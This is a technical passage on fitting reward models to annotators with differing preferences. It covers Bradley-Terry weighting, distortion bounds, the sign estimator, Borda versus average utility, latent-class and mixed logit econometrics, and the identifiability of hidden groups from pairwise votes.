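Suppose $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Stein's lemma, a standard fact about normal variables, states that $\mathbb{E}[g(x)\,x]=\Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)]$ for smooth functions $g$. The gradient of $\sigma(\theta\cdot x)$ is $\sigma'(\theta\cdot x)\,\theta$. Applying the lemma to both sides and cancelling $\Sigma$ leaves

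$$\hat\theta\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[w(\theta)\,\theta\big],\qquad w(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma'(\theta\cdot x)\big].$$

The fitted vector is thus a weighted average of people's taste vectors. Since $\sigma'=\sigma(1-\sigma)$, a person's weight $w(\theta)$ is the variance of their choices, averaged over the pairs. Someone who chooses 50/50 on a pair has a variance of 0.25, and someone who chooses 98/2 has a variance of 0.02, so more decided people get less weight.

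The fit caps the influence of people with extremely strong tastes. Aouad and colleagues conclude that it ignores these people altogether, but the formula doesn't support this. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of a person's score gaps over the pairs shown. The weight is 0.207 at $s=1$ and 0.039 at $s=10$. A person's influence on the result is the weight times the strength of the taste, which is 0.207 at $s=1$ and 0.393 at $s=10$. As $s$ grows further, the weight falls in proportion to $1/s$, so the influence levels off at $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx 0.399$. Compared with $s=1$, tastes ten times as strong have 1.9 times the influence, and tastes a hundred times as strong have hardly more than that.

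The cap hurts a minority with strong preferences. Suppose a majority with $s=1$ and a minority with $s=10$ want exactly opposite things. Average utility favours the minority once it exceeds 9% of the population, but the fitted vector does so only above 34%. The cap also helps a minority with weak preferences. If 30% of people have $s=1$ and the other 70% have $s=10$, the minority accounts for 4% of total preference strength but 18% of the influence on the fit. The fitted vector still favours the majority when the two groups want opposite things, but by less than average utility would.

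The strength of an annotator's preferences is measured relative to the response pairs in the dataset. An annotator who cares enormously about medical accuracy looks undecided in a dataset where accuracy hardly varies, and so gets a large weight. The exact weights also depend on feature differences being normally distributed, which may not be true of real responses.

When taste vectors are normally distributed, the fitted linear score can't overturn a unanimous preference. It is a weighted average of the taste vectors with positive weights, so if every vector ranks one response above another, the average does too. Without normality, this can fail. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem of Ge and colleagues that, for the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of similar losses, there are populations in which everyone prefers one response and the fitted linear score ranks it lower. The same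 few parameters have to fit every comparison, and feature directions with many comparisons or large differences influence the fit most. The fit can therefore reverse a unanimous preference that lies in a direction with less influence. This cannot happen when each response has its own free score, because the response that everyone prefers also has the higher Borda count.

### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

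No way of fitting the same anonymous votes can always recover the ranking by average utility. In the 70/30 population of the joke example, 51.7% of votes favour the joke, although the average gap is −0.5. If everybody instead scored the joke 0.069 above the alternative, it would still get 51.7% of votes, but the average gap would be +0.069. Anonymous comparisons from the two populations have identical distributions, so any method must give both the same ranking, which will be wrong for one of them.

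Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that nobody can learn the average-reward ranking from anonymous data when there are at least two responses and at least two types of annotator, whatever continuous rule links score gaps to choices. They also show that the usual kinds of estimator can't recover how much score gaps vary between people, which rules out even an approximate correction.

Richer data change this. If one annotator of every type judges each pair, average reward becomes recoverable through a curious route. With $K$ types, the probability that all of them choose $a$ is the product of the terms $\sigma(\Delta_u)$, where $\Delta_u$ is type $u$'s score gap, and the probability that all choose $b$ is the product of the terms $\sigma(-\Delta_u)$. Since $\sigma(\Delta)/\sigma(-\Delta)=e^{\Delta}$,

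$$\frac{P(\text{all choose }a)}{P(\text{all choose }b)}=e^{\sum_u\Delta_u}=e^{K\bar\Delta},$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap. A developer can therefore keep only the unanimous verdicts and fit an ordinary softmax to them, with the gap multiplied by $K$.

Keeping only unanimous labels discards almost all the data. A panel of ten that mirrors the 70/30 population is unanimous only about once in 10,300 tries. When it is, the odds are $e^{5}$, or 148 to 1, that it chose the plain answer, which is correct by average utility. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly on such labels and reliably finds the best policy must discard every case of disagreement. They suggest fitting a reward model for each type and averaging the scores instead.

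Recording how long annotators take to decide may also help, as *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes. The paper uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, which predicts choices and decision times together and agrees with Bradley-Terry on choices alone.

### How much average utility a fit can lose

A method that can't always find the best response might still find a good one. Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss by distortion, a concept from voting theory. Distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person chooses $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(a)-u(b)))$, so a larger $\eta$ means more decisive people.

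Their lower bound for all methods comes from a single construction. A small share $q$ of people value response $a$ at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value $a$ at 0 and every other response at some tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Choose $q$ so that $a$ wins exactly half of its comparisons, which for small $\varepsilon$ requires

$$q\big(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12\big)\approx(1-q)\,\frac{\eta\varepsilon}{4}.$$

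Everyone is indifferent among the other responses, so every vote in the population splits evenly and nothing in the data marks $a$ out. Yet the average utility of $a$ is $q$, while that of any other response is $(1-q)\varepsilon$. Their ratio is

$$\frac{q}{(1-q)\varepsilon}\approx\frac{\eta/4}{\sigma(\eta)-1/2}=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

At $\eta=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the group that wants $a$ is 4.8% of the population, and $a$ is worth five times as much on average as any other response. If there are many responses, a method can find $a$ only by chance. This argument covers data with one comparison per person. With more comparisons per person, the bound still holds for any method that seldom picks a response that loses to every other response, such as a single softmax.

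The ratio measures how far the softmax curve bends away from a straight line by dividing its slope at zero by its average slope up to the largest possible gap. If the curve were straight, vote shares would convert directly into average utilities, so Gölz and colleagues prove upper bounds by placing the curve between two straight lines. The argument for a single softmax uses this step twice, which squares the ratio.

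| Decisiveness $\eta$ | Distortion that no method can guarantee to beat | Guarantee for a single softmax without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The squared figure, $\eta^2/4$, may be pessimistic. For large $\eta$, the worst case that Gölz and colleagues could construct for a single softmax has distortion of about $\eta$, roughly twice the unavoidable minimum, so the true worst-case distortion lies between about $\eta$ and $\eta^2/4$. The table shows that a single softmax can lose very little when people are indecisive.

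These guarantees fail once the policy has to stay near a reference policy. Let $\eta=10$. Almost everyone values $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0, but 0.03% of people value only $b$, at 1. Suppose $c$ appears in the comparisons ten thousand times as often as $a$ or $b$. Then $b$ beats $c$ 0.035% of the time and $a$ beats $c$ 0.027% of the time, so the fit scores $b$ higher. This would do no harm if the policy could choose $c$. But if the reference policy almost never produces $c$, and the KL limit keeps the trained policy from doing so much more often, the trained policy picks $b$ over $a$, even though $a$ has more than 300 times the average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss in such cases can grow exponentially with $\eta$, and without any limit if the developer may choose pairs in a correlated way. Their construction needs comparisons very unlike what the reference policy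 produces, and they leave open how large the loss can be when the two match.

An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the minimum in the table in all of these settings. It uses no scores and searches for the policy with the best worst-case chance of beating a rival policy in a vote. This protects average utility because the policy that maximises it is one of the rivals.

### The sign estimator

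Distortion bounds cover every possible population, including unlikely ones. Aouad and colleagues reply that anonymous votes are enough to recover average utility if tastes are symmetric about their mean. People can still differ a great deal under this condition, and normally distributed tastes, the usual choice in mixed logit, satisfy it.

Write a person's score gap between $a$ and $b$ as $d+e$, where $d$ is the population average and $e$ is that person's deviation from it. Symmetry means that $e$ and $-e$ have the same distribution. The share of votes for $a$ is

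$$g(d)=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(d+e)\big],$$

which increases with $d$. At $d=0$, symmetry gives $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(e)]=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(-e)]$. Because $\sigma(-e)=1-\sigma(e)$, this also equals $1-\mathbb{E}[\sigma(e)]$, so $g(0)=\tfrac12$. The share of votes for $a$ therefore exceeds one half exactly when the average gap favours $a$. The size of the majority depends on how much people differ, but its direction does not.

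The sign estimator chooses scores whose predicted winners agree with as many individual votes as possible, without trying to match vote shares. On any pair, predicting the majority's choice gives the most agreement. Under symmetry, the average utilities predict that choice on every pair, so no other scores can agree with more votes, and any scores that agree with as many must order the compared pairs in the same way. The developer doesn't have to estimate the mixture or know who cast which vote.

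The ordinary fit is not guaranteed to point in the direction of the mean taste vector, even when tastes are symmetric. Suppose half the population has the taste vector $(2,-1)$ and half has $(0,1)$, so the mean is $(1,0)$, and the two feature differences are independent standard normal variables. By the variance formula, the first half, which has stronger preferences, gets a weight of 0.141 and the second half gets 0.207. The fitted vector points along $(0.28,\,0.07)$, 13 degrees away from the mean, and has a positive coefficient on the second feature even though the average taste for it is zero.

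The number of agreements changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot maximise it, and maximising it exactly is computationally intractable in general. Aouad and colleagues replace the count with a smooth curve that they sharpen during training. Using the logistic loss instead would bring back the ordinary fit. For linear scores, they prove that the error in the estimated direction of the average taste vector shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/3}$ with $n$ comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times the data. They also report smaller errors than the ordinary fit on simulated annotators whose tastes were not symmetric.

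The more serious limitation is the symmetry condition. In the 70/30 population the average gap is −0.5, so the majority type deviates from it by +1.5 and the minority type by −3.5. Symmetry would require a deviation of −1.5 to be as common as one of +1.5, but nobody has a deviation of −1.5. Most votes favour the joke, so the sign estimator ranks it higher, as the ordinary fit does. A population with two types is symmetric only if each type makes up exactly half, so any population with a majority type and a minority type violates the condition. The sign estimator may still get the order right in such a population, but the proof no longer guarantees it. The theorem suits smooth variation in taste around a common centre much better than a small group with an unusual objection.

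### Whether average utility is the right target

All of these results treat a departure from average utility as an error. Aouad and colleagues defend that standard with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under the theorem, society must rank options by the sum of utilities if individuals and society both follow the axioms of expected utility, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is. They acknowledge that the theorem concerns choices between lotteries, while annotators choose between definite responses. A score gap measured relative to the noise in someone's choices need not be the utility summed in the theorem.

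Shirali and colleagues argue that a method for combining different types' scores should depend only on what choices can reveal. Adding five points to all of one type's scores changes no choice, so it shouldn't change how the method ranks responses. A weighted sum passes this test because every response gains the same amount. Ranking responses by the worst-off type's score fails because the extra points can change which type is worst off. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums pass, and they see little reason to weigh people unequally. They add that a policymaker might still want to favour disadvantaged groups.

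One defence of the Borda count is that it limits the influence of intense preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when people choose consistently, a response's Borda count equals its average percentile across their individual rankings. Percentiles are bounded, so no group can dominate by caring more intensely. They warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses and marking down polarising ones.

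The usual complaint about Borda is that it favours bland options. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of people love long summaries, one third love short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. The medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons against each rival and comes first, although its average utility is 1 and theirs is 1.33. Similarly, when Pew asked how likely people were to consider an electric car, the Borda order put first an option that was only the second or third choice of every political group. Whether that is a flaw or a decent compromise depends on what the ranking is for. Borda also gives annotators a reason to rank their favourite's closest rival lower than they really would.

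Supporters of majority rule object instead that Borda can pass over a response that beats every other head to head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes and as happened to response A in the table above. Developers can move towards majority rule by replacing the individual votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting, as many already do. Halpern and colleagues explain that this ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy show that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can make it respect both unanimous preferences and consistent majorities.

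Neither change would help the students who need the Pell Grant. Most customers prefer not to read about it, so majority rule and Borda both leave it out. The reason to include it is how much it matters to those students, which a developer would have to learn from something other than anonymous votes.

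## Latent-class and mixed logit in studies of human choice

Unlike anonymous votes, the surveys econometricians use usually record several choices by each person and describe the options by measured features such as price or travel time. A mixture of logits often fits such data much better than a single softmax, but it is harder to establish whether the groups it finds are real.

### Fitting latent classes

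A latent-class logit divides people into a fixed number of types, called classes. In an early use from marketing, Kamakura and Russell (*A Probabilistic Choice Model for Market Segmentation and Elasticity Structure*, 1989) split the buyers in one product category into segments that differed in which brands they liked and how strongly they reacted to prices. They used the segments to study competition between national brands and private labels.

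Suppose person $i$ makes $T$ choices $y_{i1},\dots,y_{iT}$. If the person belongs to class $k$, the whole sequence has probability $P_{ik}=\prod_t P_k(y_{it})$. Nobody knows the class, so the log-likelihood averages over all of them:

$$\ln L=\sum_i\ln\Big(\sum_k w_kP_{ik}\Big).$$

The product over choices sits inside the sum over classes because a person stays in the same class for all $T$ choices. If the data didn't record who made each choice, every choice would need its own sum over classes.

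Pacifico (2012), in *Fitting nonparametric mixed logit models via expectation-maximization algorithm*, gives a step-by-step recipe for maximising this likelihood, based on a method that Train (2008), in *EM algorithms for nonparametric estimation of mixing distributions*, had suggested. Expectation-maximisation (EM) treats class membership as missing information. It starts from a guess at the shares and scores, and uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each person is to belong to each class:

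$$h_{ik}=\frac{w_kP_{ik}}{\sum_j w_jP_{ij}}.$$

It then sets each share $w_k$ to the average of $h_{ik}$ over all people and refits the scores of class $k$ with an ordinary softmax, weighting person $i$'s choices by $h_{ik}$. The two steps alternate until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose 100 annotators each judge five pairs of a terse and a detailed answer. Seventy of them choose the terse answer four times, and the other thirty choose it once. We first guess that there are two equally large classes, which choose the terse answer 70% and 30% of the time. Under that guess, an annotator with four terse choices is $(0.7/0.3)^3\approx 12.7$ times as likely to come from the first class as from the second. The probability of belonging to the first class is therefore 93% for these annotators, and 7% for those with one terse choice. Refitting the classes with these probabilities as weights puts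 67% of annotators in the first class and changes the choice probabilities to 78% and 29%. Repeating these steps converges to a first class with 71% of annotators and choice probabilities of 79% and 21%.

The result depends on the initial guess. If both classes start with the same scores, $h_{ik}$ equals $w_k$ for everybody, and the algorithm never separates the classes. Other poor guesses lead to a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Greene and Hensher (2002) call good starting values crucial in *A Latent Class Model for Discrete Choice Analysis*, and analysts often run the algorithm from many random starts.

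The analyst also has to choose the number of classes. An extra class can't make the best possible fit worse, so the likelihood alone would always favour more of them. The usual test for comparing a small model with a larger one doesn't apply here either. Removing a class amounts to setting its share to zero, at the very edge of the permitted range, and the scores of an empty class could be anything. Analysts therefore often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

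$$\text{BIC}=-2\ln L+m\ln N,$$

where $m$ is the number of free parameters and $N$ the sample size, and choose the model with the lowest value. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) replaces $\ln N$ with 2, so it usually allows more classes.

Zhang and colleagues describe a method that starts with one softmax and adds types one at a time. To find a new type, it searches for the taste vector that best predicts the observed choices, weighting each choice by the inverse of the probability that the current mixture gives it, so the choices that the mixture predicts worst count most. This should help find a small group with unusual tastes, although careless answers also get large weights.

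### Fitting a spread of tastes

Mixed logit replaces latent classes with a continuous distribution of tastes. The analyst assumes a shape for this distribution, such as a normal curve for each feature, and estimates its mean and spread. The probability of a choice is then an integral over tastes, which usually has no exact formula.

Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, explain how to approximate it by simulation. For a candidate mean and spread, the computer draws $R$ taste vectors $\theta^1,\dots,\theta^R$ from the distribution. It calculates the probability of a person's whole sequence of choices under each draw and takes the average:

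$$\tilde P_i=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\prod_{t}P(y_{it}\mid\theta^{r}).$$

A search then adjusts the mean and spread to maximize the sum of $\ln\tilde P_i$. It reuses the same underlying random numbers throughout, because new ones would make the likelihood vary randomly from step to step.

Too few simulation draws make the estimates of a mixed logit less reliable. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, fitted a mixed logit to a survey about cars. The standard error for the spread of tastes for luggage space was 1.7 with 250 draws per person and 2.8 with 50.

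The fitted distribution describes the population, but an analyst can use Bayes' rule to combine it with one person's choices and estimate that person's tastes. Revelt and Train tested this on simulated customers whose true tastes they knew. The tastes had a standard deviation of 1, and each choice was among three options. Assigning everybody the population average gave an average error of 0.8. Using one choice per person reduced the error to 0.72, ten choices to about 0.45, and fifty to 0.25. These simulations used the true population distribution, so an analyst who has to estimate it would probably do somewhat worse.

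They also applied the method to a survey in which households made 8 to 12 choices between electricity suppliers. They kept each household's last choice out of the estimation and then predicted it. Predictions that used the household's own earlier choices were far more accurate than those based on the population distribution alone.

### What the approximation theorem guarantees

McFadden and Train prove that mixed logits can approximate any random utility model that meets certain conditions. For any tolerance $\eta>0$, some mixed logit has choice probabilities within $\eta$ of the model's for every menu and every kind of person that the conditions cover.

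The conditions are fairly mild. The measured features of options and people must lie within bounded ranges (formally, a compact set), and menus must contain a limited number of options that remain distinguishable. Utility must be bounded and change continuously with the features, and exact ties must have probability zero. People's tastes must also be settled before they see the options, which excludes annotators whose tastes shift with the menu.

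The proof first replaces the true utility function with a polynomial, which can approximate any continuous function on a compact set as closely as desired. A polynomial is a sum of terms such as price, price squared and price times speed, each multiplied by a coefficient. If the coefficients vary between people, the sum is the expression $\theta\cdot z$ used in mixed logit, with a long list of features. The proof then adds a very small amount of Gumbel noise to each option, so that each person's choices follow a softmax. Because ties have probability zero, nearly everyone has a clear favourite, and a small enough error changes the choices of very few people.

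The theorem therefore assumes that the analyst can add features and choose the distribution of tastes, so its guarantee doesn't extend to a mixed logit with normal tastes over a short, fixed list of features. McFadden and Train acknowledge that it doesn't show how many terms are enough or which family of distributions to use, but they cite simulations in which fairly simple models, including latent-class models with few classes, captured quite complicated patterns.

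A mixture can match the choice probabilities without recovering the right groups. The theorem establishes that at least one good mixture exists, but several very different mixtures may fit equally well. Whether the data are enough to identify the right one depends on the menus and on how many choices each person makes.

Even a very large dataset may reveal average tastes much better than group membership. In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) trained a mixture with eight sets of tastes on 98 million choices by simulated people deciding who should receive humanitarian aid. The fitted model ranked seven ethical criteria by importance in the correct order. It was less accurate at sorting people into their true groups, scoring 0.671 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

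### What mixtures found in the field

*Mixed Logit With Repeated Choices* (Revelt and Train, 1998) studied households' choices of appliances when their electricity company offered rebates or loans on efficient models. A companion paper, *Incentives for Appliance Efficiency in a Competitive Energy Environment*, used 6,081 refrigerator choices by 401 customers of Southern California Edison. Most of the choices were between a standard model and an efficient one that cost more but saved electricity.

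Apart from its monetary value, the offer of a rebate had an average effect of 0.02, practically zero. But the effect varied between customers with a standard deviation of 1.30, so the offer put off nearly half of them and reassured the rest. Revelt and Train suggest that some customers took a rebate as proof that the company believed its own claims about savings, while others suspected that the appliance was too poor to sell without one. With a single softmax, the offer would have appeared to make no difference to anyone beyond the price cut.

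Greene and Hensher fitted a single logit, a mixed logit and a latent-class logit to the same data. They interviewed 274 drivers in New Zealand, each of whom made 16 choices among a two-lane road, a four-lane road and a four-lane road with a grass median. The roads also differed in travel time, cost, curviness and how much of the trip the driver would spend with another vehicle close behind. The log-likelihood rose from −4,095.2 for the single logit to −3,594.6 for the mixed logit and −3,532.9 for the latent-class logit with three classes.

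Log-likelihoods are hard to interpret on their own. Dividing a log-likelihood by the number of choices and taking the exponential gives the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the choices people made. For the mixtures, these probabilities take into account each person's earlier answers.

| Data | Model | Log-likelihood | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
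| New Zealand roads, three options | Single logit | −4,095.2 | 39% |
| | Mixed logit | −3,594.6 | 44% |
| | Three classes | −3,532.9 | 45% |
| Sydney routes, two options | Single logit | −1,104.4 | 51% |
| | Two classes | −914.0 | 58% |
| | Three classes | −848.0 | 60% |

Random guessing would give 33% for the New Zealand roads and 50% for the Sydney routes, which come from a more recent study described below. Both mixtures clearly improved on the single logit, but the choices remained hard to predict.

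Drivers in the three New Zealand classes had different preferences. The largest class, with 41% of drivers, was very sensitive to cost and would pay only NZ$1.26 to save an hour on a two-lane road. Another 27% strongly disliked being tailgated and would pay NZ$7.33. The remaining 32% strongly preferred four-lane roads and would pay NZ$3.39.

Greene and Hensher's coefficients also show how similar totals can hide these differences. Suppose a driver on a two-hour trip must choose between a two-lane road and an otherwise identical four-lane road with a median. The single logit predicts that 72% of drivers choose the four-lane road. The latent-class model predicts 70%, an average of 98% in the class that likes wide roads, 73% in the class that dislikes tailgating and 45% in the class that watches costs. This last class is the largest, and it slightly prefers the two-lane road, although the single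 logit predicts a clear preference for the four-lane road.

The comparison between the two mixtures is less clear than the log-likelihoods suggest. Greene and Hensher let only the tastes for travel time vary in their mixed logit, so it could not have found a group unusually sensitive to cost. They also fixed the spread of each travel-time taste in proportion to its mean, so that nobody would prefer a longer trip. The mixed logit therefore had seven free parameters, as many as the single logit, while the three-class model had 23. The BIC favours the three classes by 34 points if $N$ is the number of drivers, but favours the mixed logit by 11 if $N$ is the number of choices.

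The two mixtures also gave different forecasts. If travel time on the two-lane road rose by half, its share would fall by 9.3 percentage points under the mixed logit but by only 3.0 under the latent-class model. The single logit's forecast was a fall of 4.6 points. Greene and Hensher concluded that neither mixture was clearly better.

In *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework*, Sfeir, Hess and colleagues (2025) studied drivers who learned from experience. Participants in Sydney chose 20 times between a route that always took five minutes and one that took either two or seven minutes and averaged four minutes. They made half the choices in a driving simulator, where they sat through the journey, and half in an online questionnaire.

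The improvement in log-likelihood from −1,104.4 with a single logit to −848.0 with three classes overstates the value of the classes, because the single logit fitted only one number, the overall share choosing each route, while the latent-class model could also take account of whether a choice was real or hypothetical. A fairer comparison is between models that all included this distinction and also let drivers learn from each trip. Their log-likelihoods were −962.9 with one class, −870.2 with two, −803.5 with three and −786.2 with four. The three-class model had the best BIC and the four-class model had the best AIC.

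About 49% of participants belonged to a class that mostly chose the variable route in both the simulator and the questionnaire. Another 22% preferred the variable route in the simulator but the reliable one in the questionnaire. The other 29% switched between routes often. Pooling all participants would have hidden the second group's reversal, which matters to anyone who uses hypothetical questions to predict behaviour.

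These classes were fairly stable. When Sfeir and colleagues refitted the model from 15 random starts, the log-likelihood ranged from −802.7 to −818.4 and the description of the classes stayed the same. But the study was small, and they warn against treating the classes as types of traveller in the wider population. They also removed participants who had chosen the same route every time, who may have had the most definite tastes. Removing them helped reduce the sample from 103 to 83.

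Better fit can also have causes other than differences between people. These studies mostly assumed that a feature's effect on the score is linear. If the second hour of driving is much worse than the first, extra classes may partly compensate for the linear assumption. Salvadé and Hillel (2026), in *A unified interpretable choice modelling framework with non-linear utility functions*, tested flexible curves in nine choice models, including mixed logit and latent-class logit, on two travel datasets. The curves predicted new choices better than straight lines in 35 of 36 comparisons. A neural-network reward model already has flexible scores, so adding classes may improve it less than it improves a linear model.

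### How each model treats a small group

Suppose 90% of annotators mildly like jokes, with a taste of +1, and 10% find them offensive, with a taste of −4. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. A normal distribution with this mean and spread puts 37% of people below zero, but only 1% below −3. It therefore replaces a small group that objects strongly with a large one that mostly objects mildly. A fitted mixed logit would give somewhat different figures, but a normal curve has only one peak, so it cannot have a separate one at −4.

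Assuming that tastes are normally distributed can also imply preferences that nobody holds. In the refrigerator study, the taste for savings on electricity bills had a mean of 3.03 and a standard deviation of 2.24, which implies that about 9% of customers preferred smaller savings. Revelt and Train acknowledge that some customers may have distrusted promises of big savings, but they also point out that a normal distribution always produces such a group, "whether or not this is true".

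The car survey that McFadden and Train analysed is a more extreme case. Each of its 4,654 respondents made one choice among six vehicles. The fitted taste for luggage space had a mean of 1.70 and a standard deviation of 5.99. Taken literally, this means that 39% of people wanted less luggage space. McFadden and Train suspected that such large spreads also reflected similarities between vehicles that the survey hadn't measured.

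A latent-class logit can give a small group a class of its own, but only if the analyst allows enough classes. Suppose the annotators also have strong views on length. Half want short answers and half want long ones, and 10% of each half find jokes offensive. With only two classes, the best fit is likely to separate people by preferred length, because that explains more of their choices. Each class then contains nine people who like jokes for every one who is offended. A joke wins 66% of the comparisons in both classes, so both get a score gap of about +0.66 in favour of jokes, and neither class's scores show that some annotators find jokes offensive.

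Adding a third class would solve this, but BIC makes small classes hard to justify. In the New Zealand study, a fourth class would have added eight parameters, so it would have had to raise the log-likelihood by at least 22 points, even with $N$ set to the number of drivers. If that class held 5% of the sample, nearly all of the gain would have had to come from 14 drivers. Nowak cites a rule of thumb of about 200 respondents per subgroup, which means recruiting about 4,000 annotators if the subgroup makes up 5% of them.

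Some models combine classes with a continuous spread. One option in Train's 2008 paper is a mixture of several continuous distributions, each with its own weight. *Revealing additional dimensions of preference heterogeneity* also allows tastes to vary within each class. Such a model could represent both the mild differences among people who like jokes and the separate group who object to them. However, it has more parameters to estimate, and a group still has to be large enough to show up in the data.

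People may differ in how they decide as well as in what they like. *Modeling Preference and Structural Heterogeneity in Consumer Choice* shows in simulations that ignoring either difference can lead analysts to misread the segments in a market. A class of annotators who seem to prefer long answers might include some who value detail and others who use length as a shortcut for judging quality.

### Different tastes or different consistency

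Because scores are measured relative to the noise, a person's fitted tastes also reflect how consistently that person chooses. Let $\tau_i$ be the tastes of person $i$ and let $\lambda_i$, which econometricians call the scale, play the part of the reliability factor described earlier. The score of an option with features $z$ is then

$$\theta_i\cdot z=\lambda_i\,\tau_i\cdot z.$$

Choices reveal only the product $\theta_i=\lambda_i\tau_i$. A latent-class model could therefore find two classes whose members have the same preferences but differ in how carefully they answer.

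Ratios between coefficients can rule out the simplest version of this problem, because the scale cancels. In the New Zealand study, the cost-conscious class had a coefficient on cost 3.3 times as large as that of the class that disliked tailgating, but its coefficient on tailgating was only about an eighth as large. These two ratios would be equal if the classes differed only in consistency, so the classes had different priorities.

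The Sydney data are harder to interpret. In the three-class model without learning, Sfeir and colleagues estimated that a third of participants belonged to a class that chose the reliable route 52% of the time in the simulator and 43% in the questionnaire. These people may have found the two routes about equally good or been trying out both, or some may not have been paying much attention. In their preferred model, exploration accounts for part of the switching between routes, and sensitivity to expected travel times is lower.

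Differences in taste can also look like noise. McFadden and Train devised a test for whether a single softmax needs to be replaced by a mixture. It uses the fact that when tastes for a feature vary, options far from the menu's average on that feature get slightly higher scores. The increase is roughly half the variance of the taste times the squared distance from the average. With only two options, this pulls the choice probabilities towards 50%, as extra noise would.

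They tried the test on simulated samples of 1,000 choices, each among three options. In one experiment, the two halves of the population had opposite tastes for a feature, 1.5 and −0.5. At the usual 5% significance level, the test detected the difference in only 8.2% of samples, barely above its false-positive rate. In another, half the people cared only about one feature and the other half only about a second, and the test detected this in 39.8% of samples. Failure to reject the single softmax is therefore weak evidence that people agree, at least when each person makes only one choice.

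Econometricians have disagreed about how much of the variation they find is variation in scale. Denzil Fiebig, Michael Keane and colleagues argued in 2010 that the usual mixed logit, with normally distributed tastes, left out this variation in scale. They proposed a generalised model that gives each person a single random multiplier on all their coefficients. The model can describe both people who nearly always follow one feature and people who choose almost at random. In all ten datasets they examined, a model with such a multiplier had a better BIC than the usual mixed logit.

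Stephane Hess and Kenneth Train replied in 2017 that variation in scale is just one reason a person's coefficients might be large or small together. A mixed logit with freely correlated coefficients already allows for this variation. They also argued that none of the available models can separate scale from other causes of correlation. If people who care a lot about accuracy also tend to care a lot about tone, this will appear as consistency in a model with a common multiplier.

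Their argument undermines the interpretation of the better fit in the ten datasets, not the fit itself. It also shows why the refrigerator study's restrictions can matter. That study assumed that tastes for different features were independent and that everyone had the same coefficient on price, so a customer who simply answered more consistently could look like one who was willing to pay more for every dollar of savings.

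The distinction often makes little difference when predicting choices, because only $\theta_i$ enters the softmax. It matters for average utility, which requires a point of utility to mean the same for everyone. Transport economists can avoid part of the problem by dividing by the coefficient on cost, which cancels the scale and expresses each person's tastes in dollars, though a dollar may still be worth more to a poor driver than to a rich one. Comparisons between chatbot answers have no price. Dividing by the coefficient on length, for example, would show how many extra words an annotator would accept to avoid a joke, but not whether one annotator objects to the joke more strongly than another.

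## When preference data can reveal hidden groups

Statisticians call a model identifiable if different populations always produce different data in the long run, so that enough data would rule out every population except the true one. (Swapping the groups' labels doesn't count as a difference.) If the model isn't identifiable from some kind of data, collecting more data of that kind won't make it identifiable.

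### Opposite tastes cancel out

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a simple population whose groups are invisible in paired comparisons. Half the annotators have a taste vector $b$ and the other half have the exact opposite, $-b$. Suppose each annotator judges one pair, and the two responses' features differ by $x$. Because $\sigma(-t)=1-\sigma(t)$, the share choosing the first response is

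$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(b\cdot x)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-b\cdot x)=\tfrac12.$$

This holds for every pair and every $b$, including $b=0$, where nobody cares about any of the features. A population sharply divided over long answers therefore produces the same votes as one indifferent to length.

More generally, suppose people's tastes vary in any way, and write $B=\theta\cdot x$ for a person's score gap on some pair. If the analyst shrinks the difference between the responses by a factor $s$, the vote share is approximately

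$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(sB)]\approx\frac12+\frac{s\,\mathbb{E}[B]}{4}-\frac{s^3\,\mathbb{E}[B^3]}{48}+\dots$$

Only odd powers of $B$ appear, so the votes reveal the average of $B$ and of its cube, but not the average of its square, which is needed to measure how much people differ. In effect, anonymous votes on pairs show only how much more common each taste is than its exact opposite.

### What a third option adds

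Suppose half the annotators have a taste of +2 for length and half have a taste of −2. They choose among a terse, a medium and a detailed answer, with lengths of −1, 0 and 1. The medium answer scores 0 for everyone, so its share is

$$\frac{1}{e^{2}+1+e^{-2}}=0.117.$$

If no annotator cared about length, the medium answer's share would be a third. A single softmax with a free score for each answer could fit the low share by scoring the medium answer below the others. But the model would then predict that the medium answer wins only 21% of its paired comparisons with the terse one, when in this population it wins half.

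With three options, the even powers no longer vanish. If one option has a score of $t$ and the other two have scores of 0, the first option's share is

$$\frac{e^{t}}{e^{t}+2}=\frac13+\frac{2t}{9}+\frac{t^2}{27}-\frac{t^3}{81}-\dots$$

No coefficient in this series is zero, so small changes in the features reveal the average of every power of people's scores. These averages, called moments, usually determine the whole distribution.

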